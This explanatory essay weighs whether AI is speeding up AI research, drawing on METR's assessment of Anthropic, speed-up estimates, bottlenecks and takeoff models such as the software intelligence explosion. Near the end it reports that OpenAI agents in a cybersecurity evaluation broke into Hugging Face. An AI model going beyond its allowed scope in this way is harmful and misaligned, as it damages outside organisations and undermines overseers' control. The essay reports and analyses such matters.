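Heavy use of AI doesn't prove that research is going faster. The best outside evidence on that is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Staff from METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on unreleased models, computing power and staffing. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

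The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's estimate as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the same data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. One explanation is that Anthropic's older scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise. Another is that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

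The public data alone are less convincing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the scores of released models would also fit a single jump when Claude Mythos Preview appeared, followed by progress at the old rate. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI.) The scores of unreleased models make a lasting acceleration more likely.

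METR's very uncertain guess was that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the researchers were confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain it, and thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. That fits Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), which found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, such as ChatGPT's "thinking" versions.

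Outsiders can't check most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it, explaining that it could help other developers. METR also wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. In a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but that the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

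Anthropic's safety policy also has a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. The company meets this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, and can plausibly attribute the speedup to AI. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models.

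### How much faster are the researchers?

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks AI must be speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that AI improves through both more computing power and better methods, so if computing power keeps growing at its old rate, better methods have to supply the whole acceleration. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress. If total progress doubles to four units and computing power still contributes one, methods must contribute three, so researchers have to find improvements three times as fast. If methods already supplied two-thirds of progress, the factor is 2.5. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.

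Finding better methods takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If both matter equally, the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of each:

rate = √labour × √computing power for experiments

With the same computing power, a company would need four times the labour to double the rate of progress and nine times to triple it. Cotra raises the estimate for tripling to about ten times, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a similar figure, about twelve.

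The result depends heavily on the assumption that the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour. If the exponent were two-thirds instead of one-half, doubling the rate would take only about 3 times the labour, and tripling it about 5 times. Staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their own work are weak support, since people may overstate how much time it saves them.

In a note published by METR (2026), Thomas Kwa estimated the speed-up from the amount of code merged. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and coding and other work matter equally, the square root rule gives a speed-up of √8, or 2.8.

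These figures don't fit well with the assumption that coding and other work are needed in fixed proportions. If they were, a researcher who used to spend half her time coding could at most double her output. She would have no use for eight times as much code unless the extra lines were longer or less valuable than the old ones, which they may well be. Other people at METR disagree with Kwa, and one reader replied that his team can now test more product ideas but finds good ones about as often as before.

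### What could slow the loop?

Better AI speeds up research, which produces better AI, but several things could limit how fast this loop accelerates, most obviously the computing power available for experiments. Under the square root rule, a hundred times the labour gives only ten times the discoveries if computing power stays the same. Companies can make experiments more efficient, but new chips and data centres require factories, power lines and construction workers, so AI research depends on the slower wider economy.

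Improvements also become harder to find. Before AI helped much, companies offset this by hiring more people and buying more computers. Since they can't hire much faster now, Cotra argues that AI's contribution must keep growing just to maintain the new rate of progress.

The need to check agents' work could also limit the speed of a takeoff. Agents improve quickly on tasks where a test can show whether they succeeded, but there is no such test for choosing a research direction, and Kapoor and colleagues found that agents still do open-ended research badly. If researchers have to read everything that agents produce, their reading time will limit how fast research can go.

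METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so readers must take this conclusion largely on trust. Cotra thinks that simply extrapolating a compounding acceleration points to superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person, within a year. But such an extrapolation assumes that bottlenecks remain weak, and the public evidence covers only about a year of faster progress.

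Customers matter too, because a laboratory needs a growing budget to keep adding computers, and its revenue grows slowly if firms adopt AI slowly. Investors can cover the shortfall in revenue for years if they expect large profits later, as they have in the present data-centre boom. But a long delay in adoption could end that boom, which would slow the research.

### Three models of the loop

Davidson's model tracks "effective compute", which combines the amount of computing power with the quality of the methods. He estimates how much is needed to train AI that could do all cognitive tasks, and how much less is needed for AI that could do 20 percent of them. AI shortens the time between the two by doing part of the research. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* explains the idea with a coding assistant that does 1 percent of the work of creating a new AI. Later systems might do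 5 or 50 percent, and each would speed up the development of the next.

Davidson's estimate accounts for adoption mostly through the word "readily". He counts AI as readily able to do a task only if firms could profitably hand it over after less than a year of engineering and reorganisation, whether or not they actually do so. Assuming that AI able to do all of the economy's tasks in this sense arrives by 2100, he put the chance of going from 20 to 100 percent of tasks in under three years at about 50 percent. When he instead counted from AI that could do 20 percent of AI research to AI that could do all of it, the chance fell to about 30 percent. He expects AI to automate AI research before other work, so research is already moving faster by the time AI can do 20 percent of tasks in the wider economy.

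Davidson acknowledges that he doesn't model firms' profits. Investment rises in his model once enough people realise what AI could do, so he could miss a case where AI companies earn too little to pay for larger training runs.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) includes investment decisions. In the central loop Epoch AI describes, investors pay for computing power, which produces more capable AI that can do more tasks. This raises output, which funds further investment. By default, firms in the model don't have to go through a slow reorganisation before using AI for a task it can do.

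With its default settings, the model predicts that output will grow by 23 percent in 2027, already fast enough to double it within four years. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* calls this extremely unlikely. The model has three optional settings that restrain growth, including one for the difficulty of moving workers to other tasks, but all three are off by default. *On Not Feeling the AGI*, a commentary on the model, criticises it for leaving out regulatory, legal and social frictions, which matter most for predicting what will happen without a takeoff. The model's default growth figures are therefore better read as estimates of what AI could do in an economy with almost no adoption lags.

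Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, has studied a feedback loop in AI research that needs no adoption outside the laboratory. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson suppose that AI does all the research on better methods while the number of chips stays fixed. The result depends on r, the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles when total research effort doubles (unrelated to the r of the logistic curve). If r is above 1, each doubling comes sooner than the last, and if it is below 1, progress slows.

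Small differences in this number, r, greatly change the pace of progress. Suppose software efficiency first doubles in six months and research effort grows in step with it. Each further doubling then takes 2^((1 − r)/r) times as long as the one before. The fifth doubling takes less than four months if r is 1.2, and nearly twenty months if r is 0.7. Estimates of r come from past research, which was done by people while computing power was growing, so they may not hold for a laboratory run by AI.

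### When ability runs ahead of use

If the research loop is fast and adoption is slow, the gap between what AI can do and what people use it for will widen. Kapoor and Narayanan see slow adoption partly as protection, since it gives institutions time to adapt. This is a good argument when applied to jobs, because workers who lose a tenth of their tasks over twenty years can retrain or retire, which is much harder to do in two years.

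The delay is less useful if people don't notice what is coming. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) observed that daily life hardly changed when computers became able to converse like people, and that most of the world still thought of AI as chatbots and better search. Most users don't have the best released models, and nobody outside the companies has the unreleased ones. Legislators who judge AI by its effect on growth would see even less. With a ten-year spread time and a gain of 50 percent, AI adds only about 1 percentage point to growth in the year when a twentieth of the gain has arrived.

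Some dangers don't depend on adoption, because AI systems can harm organizations that don't use them. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as METR (August 2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*.

The gap could also close suddenly. Firms that ignored AI for ten years might not need another ten to catch up, because the AI they eventually adopted would be much better and could do part of the reorganising itself, as agents already do when companies rewrite old software. Most of the economic change in a society could then happen within a few years, after a long period of little apparent change.

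Some people inside AI companies would rather slow the research than rely on slow adoption. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. That same weekend, OpenAI published its account of how AI was speeding up its research.
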